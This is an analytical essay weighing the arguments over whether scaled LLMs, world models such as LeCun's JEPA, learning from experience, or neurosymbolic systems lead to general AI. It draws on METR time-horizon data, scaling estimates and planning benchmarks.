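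Tools let a model test its work, and copies of a model can divide a job or attack the same problem in parallel. If one copy solves a problem 10% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 independent copies will solve it. A proof checker can then identify a correct answer, but without a reliable check, the user has no good way to choose among the 30.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that systems of agents, rather than one ever-larger model, are the likely path to AGI. In their simplest design, a router sends each task to a specialist. They calculate that a single model's error falls with the number of training examples n as n^(−1/D), where D is the number of dimensions of the whole problem. With specialists, it falls as n^(−1/d), where d is the much smaller number of dimensions of the hardest specialist task. With 1,000,000 examples, a D of 12 and a d of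 3, these factors are 0.32 for the single model and 0.01 for the specialists.

The result depends heavily on Liao and colleagues' assumptions that the router makes negligible mistakes and that the single model cannot exploit any structure in the problem. In practice, though, finding such structure is a large part of what neural networks do. The proof shows why dividing up work can help, but it doesn't establish that real teams of LLMs get this advantage.

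Practical results are better evidence. Genewein and colleagues cite AI runs that translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Mathematical results such as the Riemann proof also support the case, though both kinds of work are unusually easy to check.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the successful people's times. Each AI system then makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to the results. A curve of this kind can take the form

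p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is 50%. With an h of 24 hours and a k of 1, the model would succeed on 80% of six-hour tasks and 25% of three-day tasks. The horizon measures difficulty and not how long the AI works, since AI systems are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

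The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or tenfold growth in a year. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) gave longer doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, from early 2026, forecast that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. METR's November figures show no slowdown yet.

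Statisticians and bloggers have found real weaknesses in METR's time horizon measure, but most of them affect the length of the horizon more than its growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human task times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

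In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. This weakens the evidence from the early part of the trend more than the evidence from growth since March 2025, which happened above 30 minutes.

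A more serious problem is that the tasks differ from real paid work. METR designs them to be self-contained, with clear criteria for success, and says they are "cleaner" than such work. The people whose completion times METR uses also start with little context, as a new hire would, so a 27-hour task might take an experienced employee much less time. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

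In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared METR-style extrapolations with data on work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 41 times Google's figure for the same models. But the long horizons are estimates from capability scores, not METR's measurements. The 80% standard is also harsh if staff give AI impossible tasks, and even a perfect system would fail it if more than a fifth of requests were impossible.

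Naam's figures are a good reason not to take 27 hours to mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. In a separate test, described in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee.

### If general AI needs a new method

Suppose that LeCun is right and LLMs can't become general AI. Many people conclude that it must then be far away. The blogger Scott Alexander disputes this in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something's expected future grows with its age. If the last breakthrough came y years ago, one version of the rule puts the chance of waiting more than another t years for the next at

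y / (y + t)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of waiting more than nine more years for an equally important advance is 9/18, or 50%. The chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of such an advance within three years. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% at about five years. These timelines are close to those of people who expect LLMs alone to be enough for general AI.

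Alexander adds that a new method would spread faster than the transformer did, because labs already own the computers needed to scale it up. And if LLMs stopped improving, labs would quickly try existing alternatives.

The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 81. Someone who applied the rule in 1975, eight years after the multi-layer perceptron (an early kind of neural network), would have expected the next landmark around 1983, but on Alexander's own list it came in 2010. Alexander replies that the field now has far more researchers and will soon have AI systems to help them, so the rule should, if anything, overestimate the wait. That is plausible, but it is a separate argument that assumes more researchers will find the right idea sooner.

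A new paradigm might also fall short of general AI. It might fix one weakness and leave others, and a method that learns from physical experience might need data that the labs' computers can't supply. Alexander's argument is a good reply to anyone who treats "LLMs are not enough" as proof that general AI is far off, but it doesn't show that general AI will arrive soon.

### What researchers say when asked

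In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scientific society in the field, published a panel report that included a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The question did not mention LLMs, so respondents had to decide what counted as a current approach. Someone who took it to mean larger pretraining runs could answer "unlikely" and still expect a great deal from reinforcement learning and agents. The survey also came before most of the results in this debate. METR's horizon was about an hour when AAAI published the survey, and Gemini's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad came four months later. The answers therefore don't show how many researchers now expect LLMs with reinforcement learning,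 tools and teams to reach general AI.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect 2027 to bring AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone covers only research on AI, so it is narrower than general AI. They moved their dates earlier in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. They warn that their hurried modelling may contain errors.

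### Data, power and money

One objection is that LLMs may work in principle but still stall because resources run out. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold a year, hardware spending 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these multiply to about elevenfold growth a year in effective computation, which the researchers round down to tenfold. At that rate, effective computation grows a hundredfold in two years, enough to halve the reducible loss.

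Spending can't keep growing like this for long, because at 2.5-fold a year it would be almost 100 times as high after five years. If it stopped growing, the other two factors would together still give 4.5-fold growth a year, and the hundredfold step would take about three years instead of two. That is a good reply, but better algorithms come from experiments that use the same expensive computers. Kaplan still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, 机器之心 reports, though investors may lose money on it long before it runs out.

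Single training runs are smaller than many people assume. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10^26 operations to train. On chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and draw 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, 10^26 operations would use about 100 gigawatt-hours, which a one-gigawatt data centre uses in about four days. Electricity is therefore more likely to limit the combined total of experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users than to limit any one pretraining run.

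Data is the tightest limit in the 2022 formula. If D stops at 25 trillion tokens, in the middle of LeCun's estimate for public text, the data term stays at 0.073, and the loss can't fall below 1.76 however many parameters a developer adds. Cleaner text and better training methods can lower the formula's constants. The loss of both companies' models fell sharply during 2026, which suggests that developers found ways around the shortage, though neither company has said exactly how. Reinforcement learning on a model's own output also eases the shortage, but mainly for tasks whose answers can be checked. For other work, a lab that has used up the available human text has no equally cheap substitute.

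## The case for learning from the physical world and from experience

Some critics of LLMs think the main problem is human text, and that no amount of it would produce general AI. Yann LeCun wants AI to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video. Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, wants it to learn from the results of its actions.

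### Errors that build up

LeCun has argued since at least 2023 that LLMs are bound to fail at long answers because they write one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good. An answer of n tokens is then right with probability

P = (1 − e)^n

If e is 0.01, an answer of 100 tokens is right 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens is right about 0.004% of the time. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this. *Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument with a similar formula.

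The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every mistake is permanent and that every token is equally risky. A reasoning model can notice halfway through a calculation that a result looks wrong, go back and redo it. Suppose the model goes off course with probability e at each token and, once off course, repairs the mistake with probability r at each token. The chance that it is on course after n tokens is

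P = r/(e + r) + e/(e + r) · (1 − e − r)^n

If a model has a 1% chance of making an error at each token and a 10% chance of recovering at each token after an error, the chance that its answer is on track is 91% after 100 tokens and still 91% after 1,000. Most tokens in an answer are also routine and carry little risk. If only 10 tokens in 1,000 involve a choice that could ruin the answer, and each has a 1% chance of error, the model succeeds 0.99^10 of the time, or about 90%, even if it never recovers from an error.

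A model has to notice a mistake to repair it. If r, the chance of repair at each token, is only 0.001, the chance that the model is on course after 1,000 tokens drops to 9%. LeCun's argument therefore still largely applies to work where nothing signals an error, but it is much weaker where a model can run tests or a proof checker. The Riemann proof is far longer than 1,000 tokens. Reasoning models still write one token at a time, so training and tools were enough to make long answers possible without the redesign LeCun thought necessary.

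Longer tasks still give models more chances to fail. In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord found that a constant risk of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task fitted METR's data on software tasks fairly well. But the risk has fallen quickly. A time horizon of one hour, as in March 2025, implies a failure rate of about 1.2% per minute, and a horizon of 27 hours implies about 0.04%, although METR measured the longer horizon on a different set of tasks.

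Alaswad and colleagues argue that a system with an explicit record of the current situation can correct itself more reliably than an LLM. They tested this with a game whose rules they wrote in ordinary language. Agents trained by reinforcement learning won about 79% of their games, and LLMs won 11%. The agents had practised the game and received its exact state at every turn, whereas the LLMs had only the text. The experiment shows that practice and an exact record help a great deal, but not how LLMs would do with the same advantages.

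### LeCun's position in 2026

LeCun now grants that predicting the next word works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but says that most information in the real world is much less predictable. He made this argument in a talk in Seoul on 12 October, reported in *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026), where he contrasted language with systems "that understand the real world, which turns out not to be easy". In an earlier lecture quoted by Fortune (2026), he called language systems "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world".

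This position is easier to defend than the formula, because one wrong step can ruin a proof or a piece of code. LeCun's evidence is that AI can prove theorems while robots struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training, as Jo (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI's shift to physical world*. Robots do lag far behind chatbots, but we can't tell from that alone whether the cause is the language model, the shortage of robot data or the hardware.

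### How much a child sees

LeCun often compares an LLM with a four-year-old. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun assumes that the two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them and that each carries roughly one byte a second:

57.6 million seconds × 2 million bytes per second ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

The training data for an LLM trained on 30 trillion tokens, at about three bytes each, comes to 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. By this count, the child has taken in slightly more data through the eyes in four years than the LLM has from nearly all public text. The result depends heavily on the assumptions. In a 2024 version, LeCun assumed ten bytes a second per fibre and used a smaller training set, and calculated that the child had taken in about 50 times as much data as the LLM.

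Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn from vision, because what a child sees one moment is almost exactly like what they see the next. Video software often shrinks footage a hundredfold with little visible loss, and the same reduction would leave the child with about 1% of the LLM's total. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, since a system can only learn to predict data that has some regular structure. That is true, but it means that how much a system can learn depends heavily on the data's structure, not just the number of bytes. Children who are blind from birth also learn to talk and reason without any of the visual data in the calculation.

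A more damaging objection is that machines have already watched far more video than any child. V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025 while LeCun worked there, trained on more than a million hours of video, over 60 times the child's 16,000 hours. Robots that use it still have trouble with cups and drawers, so the amount of visual data can't explain the gap between them and a four-year-old. Children choose where to look, pick things up and drop them, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. The comparison is better evidence that machines need a new way of learning than that they need more data.

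### Predicting a world that has no tokens

LeCun also argues that predicting tokens doesn't suit a continuous, noisy world. An LLM can give every token in its vocabulary a probability because there are only about a hundred thousand of them. But there are about 10^473,000 possible colour pictures of just 256 by 256 pixels, so no model can list a probability for each one.

A model could instead predict a single picture, but under the usual squared-error scoring the best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. If a car at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time, the average shows a faint car on both roads. Much of the detail in a scene, such as the movement of individual leaves, is also impossible to predict and useless for deciding what to do.

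Generative models have largely solved the problem of averaging by producing one possible future at a time. The hurricane model, for example, turns different random numbers into different forecasts. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) describes a model that combines diffusion with step-by-step prediction and generates up to a minute of video while keeping the scene consistent in 3D. This is the company's own account, and good video doesn't prove that a system can choose good actions, but it does show that "cannot be predicted" is too strong a claim. LeCun can still argue that drawing every leaf wastes computation, particularly for a robot that must compare hundreds of possible futures before it moves.

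### How JEPA works

LeCun proposed his alternative, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), in 2022. Researchers use it to build world models, internal representations that let a system predict how a situation will change. LeCun said on a podcast that "world model" was becoming a buzzword, and that he uses the term for something that lets an agent "predict the consequences of its own actions" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*).

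A JEPA starts with two views of the same scene, such as a video frame and the frame after it. In Bai's *LeMario* (2026), a small JEPA trained on the game Super Mario Bros., a network called the encoder turns each frame x into a list of 192 numbers, z. A second network, the predictor, receives the numbers for the current frame and the player's action a, and tries to predict the numbers for the next frame:

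ẑ(t+1) = predictor(z(t), a(t))

loss = distance between ẑ(t+1) and z(t+1)

Because the predictor doesn't have to generate the next frame, the encoder can leave out unpredictable details and keep the ones that matter, such as where Mario is.

This kind of training can fail in a way researchers call collapse, where the encoder gives every frame the same 192 numbers. The predictor is then always right and the loss is zero, but the numbers contain no information. One remedy is a penalty called SIGReg, which Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) use in *LeWAM*. It measures the encoder's output for many frames along random directions and raises the loss unless the values along each direction form a standard bell curve. A constant output puts every value at a single point, so it gets a large penalty. When Fu and colleagues examined an earlier JEPA trained without SIGReg on a block-pushing task, simple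 probes recovered no information about the task from its representations. Another remedy is to train the encoder first and then freeze it while the predictor learns.

A robot can then use the predictor to plan. Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, give the robot a picture of the desired result and encode it as z(goal). The software then looks for the sequence of H actions that minimises

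distance between ẑ(t+H) and z(goal)

The planner uses the model to predict where many random sequences of actions would lead, keeps those that end closest to the goal, tries new sequences similar to them, and repeats. The robot carries out the start of the best plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

### What JEPA systems have done

Planning by distance to the goal fails when a robot has to move away from the goal first. To carry a cup to the right, an arm may need to reach left to pick it up, which makes the scene look less like the goal picture. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) solves this with a second model that predicts further ahead and sets intermediate goals.

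Later systems make different improvements. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) lets a real robot arm practise for 360 episodes. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) organises its predictions around objects, and LeWAM learns to suggest promising actions and predict their results.

| Source | Test | Success rate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Real arm moving a cup | 70% | 0% without intermediate goals |
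| *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* | Real arm moving a box | 60% | 0% without intermediate goals |
| *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* | Real arm, six tasks | 53% | 22% before practice |
| *Slot-JEPA* | Simulated arm, 108 cases | 86% | 35% for V-JEPA 2.1 |
| Fu and colleagues | Ten simulated tasks | 94% | 51% for an earlier JEPA |
| Fu and colleagues | Four simulated tasks with distant goals | 46% | 11% for an earlier JEPA |

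These are large gains for one year, but nearly all the comparisons are with other JEPAs. The cup and box tests also included π0.5, a robot model built on a pretrained vision-language model, which succeeded 68% of the time with the cup and 36% with the box. With 50 trials per object, the two systems differed by only one success on the cup, but the difference on the box was substantial. The JEPA system also used about 1/77 as much training data. These results are promising for JEPA, but the systems received different kinds of instructions, since JEPA got its goal as a picture and π0.5 got its goal in words.

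JEPAs also get better with scale. Zholus and colleagues trained predictors with between 22 million and 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot, and found that prediction error fell predictably as computation grew. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping an object. The largest model is still far smaller than GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, so JEPAs may improve a lot more just by getting bigger. Supporters of LLMs can reply that they make the same argument for their own models.

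Errors also build up in JEPA. To predict several steps ahead, it feeds each prediction back in as input, much as an LLM does with tokens. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* identifies compounding errors as a main reason such planners fail on long tasks. A robot can recover by taking a new picture and a coding agent by running its program, so LeCun's formula gives no reason to prefer either approach.

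Good predictions don't guarantee good plans either. Bai's Mario model predicted the game well and could get within a few pixels of nearby targets, but it couldn't reliably jump over the first major obstacle. In driving, Choromanska (2026) found in *AD-E2E-JEPA* that the accurate existing JEPAs needed a lot of computing power, while the lighter ones were too weak for planning. A faster design missed goals 20 metres ahead by an average of 2.8 metres, most of the width of a traffic lane. *H-JEPA* (2026), which plans at several levels, improved planning on recorded robot videos, but its developers had not yet tested it in live control of a robot.

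### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun founded AMI Labs to develop this approach, but little is publicly known about its products. In September 2026 Michael Rabbat, its vice-president for world models, said the company was in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report. Begeek's *World models* (2026) adds that even partners and suppliers of world-model companies sometimes don't know exactly what those companies are working on. AMI Labs has a partnership with the healthcare company Nabla, but that alone doesn't show that its approach works. RoboJEPA came from Meta and its academic partners, and LeWAM from universities, so they are evidence for JEPA rather than for the company.

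LeCun has also made a strong claim about safety, telling Newsweek that you can give JEPA systems goals and "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals", as VentureBeat reports. But the arm that practised still failed in 56 of its 120 trials. This kind of planner searches for actions that its model predicts will reach the goal, which is a weaker guarantee. Even perfect predictions wouldn't help if someone chose a bad goal.

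Quentin Garrido, a researcher at AMI Labs, was more cautious at an event in Seoul on 14 October 2026. He said that turning predictions into useful work remains unsolved and matters more than making the predictions slightly better (김, 2026, *얀 르쿤의 AMI랩스, 로봇에 '미래 예측 능력' 심는다*). He suggested pairing world models with vision-language-action models such as π0.5, which would quickly propose actions for the world model to check. If that works, LeCun's method may end up being used alongside models that grew out of LLMs.

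### Sutton's objection

Sutton cares more about whether a machine learns from its own actions than about whether it learns from text or video. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025, he said that LLMs imitate what people say and so learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen. He also said that they have no real goal, because predicting the next token doesn't change anything in the world. When an LLM's advice turns out badly, the model doesn't learn from it. By this standard, a system that passively watches a million hours of video would have much the same problem.

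His description fits pretraining well but later training less well, because a model rewarded only when its program passes the tests does have a goal, and the result changes its parameters. When Patel raised the success of LLMs in mathematics, Sutton answered that working out what follows from mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the physical world behaves. LeCun makes almost the same distinction. The distinction is fair, but it leaves open whether reinforcement learning could also teach an LLM about the world once someone finds a suitable reward.

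Patel also suggested that imitation could give a model a useful starting point for learning by experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and so no real knowledge to start from. Results since then favour Patel. Reinforcement learning has worked on hard mathematics and code largely because pretrained models already succeed some of the time. A model that never produces a passing program gets no reward to learn from.

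Sutton thinks AI should learn more like animals do, and said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, replied in October 2025 that animals don't start from nothing. A newborn zebra can run within hours because evolution has prepared its brain, and Karpathy sees pretraining as a crude substitute for that preparation.

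Sutton sets out his positive proposal in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (April 2025), which he wrote with David Silver, the leader of DeepMind's AlphaGo project. They want agents that learn over months or years instead of in short conversations, and that are rewarded for measured results. One of their examples is a health assistant that tracks a person's sleep and activity through a wearable device. In ordinary preference training, a rater rewards the sleep advice that sounds best, but this assistant would be rewarded only if the person slept better.

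Feedback of this kind is slow. If advice takes three months to show an effect, one user provides four results a year, while a coding model can get thousands of test results in an hour. A million users would provide four million results a year, but the company would need their consent and a way to separate the effect of its advice from everything else in their lives. A poorly chosen measure could also teach the assistant the wrong thing, such as keeping people in bed longer.

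AlphaProof is one of Silver and Sutton's main examples of learning from experience. Its network is itself a language model, so its success supports training language models through experience at least as well as it supports replacing them.

### Learning after training

Continual learning means updating a system from use after its main training has ended. People learn this way all the time. A new employee who hears on Monday that a client wants prices in euros still knows it on Friday, and after a year has picked up many habits and judgements that nobody wrote down. The parameters of a typical LLM product stay fixed between releases, so a correction in one conversation doesn't change how the model behaves in the next unless the software saves it.

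Learning from experience matters for general AI because no training set can include everything a job requires. Each company has its own customers, past mistakes and unwritten rules, and it keeps changing. This is one reason a model can do well on a self-contained test yet be a poor replacement for an experienced employee. On the 2025 scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

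Continuing to train an LLM while people use it causes other problems. An LLM uses the same parameters for many skills, so changes that help with one company's invoices can damage its French or its arithmetic, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Users could deliberately teach it falsehoods. The developer would also have to keep testing the model as it changed, or pay to store and run a separate version for each customer.

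Developers use several partial substitutes. They train new releases on more recent data and with more trial and error, so the product learns from one release to the next even though the copy a person is using doesn't. Within a conversation, a model can also learn from its context, the text it can read at one time, without any change to its parameters. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book and other materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, learned to translate into it about as well as a person using the same materials.

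Context is limited, however. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, or roughly 83 hours of continuous speech at 150 words a minute, with no room left for documents or pictures. For longer jobs, the harness can let the model write notes and read them later.

The best 2026 evidence for these substitutes comes from GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. Astra's parameters were fixed throughout, so a model can clearly learn a new game without continual learning in the strict sense. But Astra did much worse when it had only its own notes than when it also had its earlier reasoning, which suggests the notes left out a lot that it needed. Learning a small game is also much easier than learning a job over a year.

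Updating the parameters can still achieve things that notes don't. AlphaProof, for example, solved more Olympiad problems when it could train further on variants of each hard one. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, a real robot arm went from 26 successes in 120 trials to 64 after practice. When the researchers halved how far the arm could move in one action, it completed 11 peg insertions, while a rival system with the same number of practice episodes completed 3. The way a system learns from experience therefore matters as well as the amount of experience.

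Both systems had a clear measure of success and a limited set of tasks. An office assistant would have to work out which of its experiences were worth learning from, often without anyone telling it whether it had done well. A fair test would give a model the same job for several months, once with notes alone and once with updates to its parameters, and compare its error rates in the first and last weeks. If notes alone produced steady improvement, Sutton's objection would matter much less in practice, even if he were right about how animals learn.

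## The case for combining language models with symbolic reasoning

LeCun and Sutton think LLMs learn from the wrong material, while Gary Marcus thinks the problem is how neural networks learn. He has argued since the 1990s that they pick up patterns in their examples without reliably forming general rules. If he is right, training on video instead of text would not solve the problem. He wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, an approach known as neurosymbolic AI.

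### The network that couldn't copy odd numbers

People easily extend a rule to new cases. *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of Marcus's 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, describes an experiment in which seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to sequences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". Afterwards they paid more attention to "wo fe fe", which breaks the pattern, than to "wo fe wo", although every syllable in both was new to them.

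In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Marcus tested whether the neural networks of the time could extend a simple rule to new inputs. The network received a ten-digit binary number and had to return it unchanged. It learned the task when he trained it on all 1,024 possible numbers. When he trained it only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, it answered 1111111111 with 1111111110. Adding units or layers didn't help.

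A simplified four-digit network shows why. It computes its last digit, y₄, as a weighted sum of the input digits:

y₄ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

After each example, training adjusts each weight:

change in wᵢ = learning rate × (correct digit − y₄) × xᵢ

In the eight even numbers from 0000 to 1110, x₄ is always 0, so training never changes w₄. If w₄ starts at a random value of 0.1, it stays at 0.1. The correct last digit is also always 0, so training pushes the other three weights for y₄ to 0. Given 1111, the network computes y₄ = 0.1, rounds it to 0 and returns 1110. The other three outputs have learned to copy, but each output has its own weights, so this does not help the fourth.

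Marcus accepted that the network's answer was a reasonable inference from its examples, but people draw a different one. More examples of the same kind don't help. A network of this type that has learned sentences like "a rose is a rose" for 999 words still fails on the thousandth, because that word has its own untrained unit.

A designer can easily solve the copying task. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) used a convolutional network. It applies the same weights at every position, so whatever it learns about the first digit also applies to the last. Its error on odd numbers was 0.00003, compared with 0.99 for a simple network. But the designer has to know in advance that all positions should work alike, and Mitchell and colleagues thought similar problems were common in machine learning. One language model they tested recognised 86% of contradictions between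 two sentences, but only 78% when they swapped the sentences.

### Does the argument apply to LLMs?

In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*, from June 2025, Marcus calls early neural networks the ancestors of LLMs and argues that neural networks still tend to break down outside the range of their training data. He cites a then-new Apple study in which reasoning models failed on larger versions of familiar puzzles. That October, he described this weakness, known as distribution shift, as the central flaw he had been writing about for nearly 30 years.

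However, the 1998 calculation doesn't carry over directly to transformers. A transformer applies the same weights at every position in a text, much as the convolutional network does. The software also splits an unfamiliar word such as "blicket" into tokens that usually appeared in the training data, and attention can copy those tokens from earlier in the text. Only experiments can test the looser claim that remains. In 1998 Marcus could say exactly which inputs lay outside the training data, but outsiders rarely know what an LLM was trained on.

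Researchers have also found something like variables inside an LLM. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama3-70B works out abstract rules like the one in the infant experiment. Attention in the early layers labels each token by its role, so that "ga na ga" becomes A B A. Attention in the middle layers predicts the next role, and attention in the later layers finds the token that fills it. After "wo fe", the model predicts A and retrieves "wo". *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) reports that transformers trained from scratch also developed the labelling step, and that this depended on the diversity of their training data rather than on the details of their architecture.

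This result supports Marcus's view that abstract reasoning needs something like symbols, but it counts against the idea that engineers must build them in. In 1998 he acknowledged that his argument might not apply to a network that implemented symbols. A mechanism that handles three-word patterns may still fail on harder ones.

### What Marcus wants to add

Marcus wants AI to have explicit variables, rules that apply to any value of those variables, and stored facts that it can look up. A spreadsheet applies such a rule when it calculates "total = price × quantity" for a price nobody has typed before. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, he argues that neural networks are good at learning but weak at generalising, while symbolic systems are good at generalising but weak at learning.

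Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025) describes one such hybrid, by the AI researcher Jiayuan Mao. A neural network recognises the objects in a picture, and a symbolic program answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. Mao says a pure neural network needs 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the hybrid needs a tenth as many to reach the same accuracy and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

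In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (April 2026), Marcus cites a Tufts University study that tested robots on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack piece by piece. With three blocks, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded in 95% of trials, against 34% for the best vision-language-action model. With four blocks, which neither had practised, the hybrid succeeded in 78% of trials and the vision-language-action models in none. The hybrid also used far less energy. But Marcus acknowledges that its designers built it for this kind of task, so its success is weak evidence about how a general-purpose system would perform.

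Stored facts have proved harder to use. Cyc, a project begun in 1984, holds more than 25 million statements. One is "people love their children", which is not true of everyone, and everyday knowledge is full of such exceptions. Leslie Kaelbling, an MIT roboticist who uses symbolic methods herself, told Scientific American that trying to turn common sense into mathematics "is almost surely a bad idea".

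### LLMs propose and a verifier checks

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, studies planning. His 2024 paper with Valmeekam and colleagues, *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argues that LLMs are good at suggesting plans but can't guarantee that the plans will work. A plan is valid if every action is possible when it happens and the last one achieves the goal. A simple program can check this if someone has written down the rules.

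Their proposal, LLM-Modulo, is a loop:

1. The LLM reads the problem and proposes a plan.
2. An external verifier checks the plan against the rules.
3. If the plan fails, the software sends the errors back to the LLM, which tries again.
4. The loop ends when a plan passes or the permitted number of rounds runs out.

Suppose block B sits on block A, block C is on the table, and the goal is to put A on C. The LLM proposes picking up A and placing it on C. The verifier rejects the first action because B is in the way. The LLM then proposes moving B to the table first, and the new plan passes.

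Any plan that passes is correct under the rules the verifier uses. If those rules omit fuel, the verifier can approve a delivery route that leaves a truck stranded. The loop also can't guarantee success, because the LLM may never propose a valid plan.

Kambhampati's group tested LLMs on 600 such problems, known as Blocksworld, with at most five blocks. In a disguised version, they renamed the actions and objects, which makes no difference to an ordinary planning program. The first two rows show the better result from two kinds of prompt.

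| System | Blocksworld | Disguised Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59% | 1% |
| GPT-4 with a verifier, up to 15 rounds | 82% | about 10% |
| o1-preview, without a verifier | 98% | 53% |

The sharp drop in performance on disguised problems was good evidence that models like GPT-4 were mostly recalling familiar plans. But OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, which the group tested later in 2024, did better without a verifier than GPT-4 did with one.

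Newer models can handle much harder problems. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly created tasks from eight planning domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a verifier served only to mark their answers. In a scrambled version of the tasks, random strings replaced all the names.

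| System | Ordinary names | Scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

Gemini recognised four of the eight domains even with scrambled names, so memory may have helped there. In the four it didn't recognise, it solved only seven fewer tasks than it did with the original names. This is strong evidence against the claim in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) that extra training merely turns planning into retrieval from memory.

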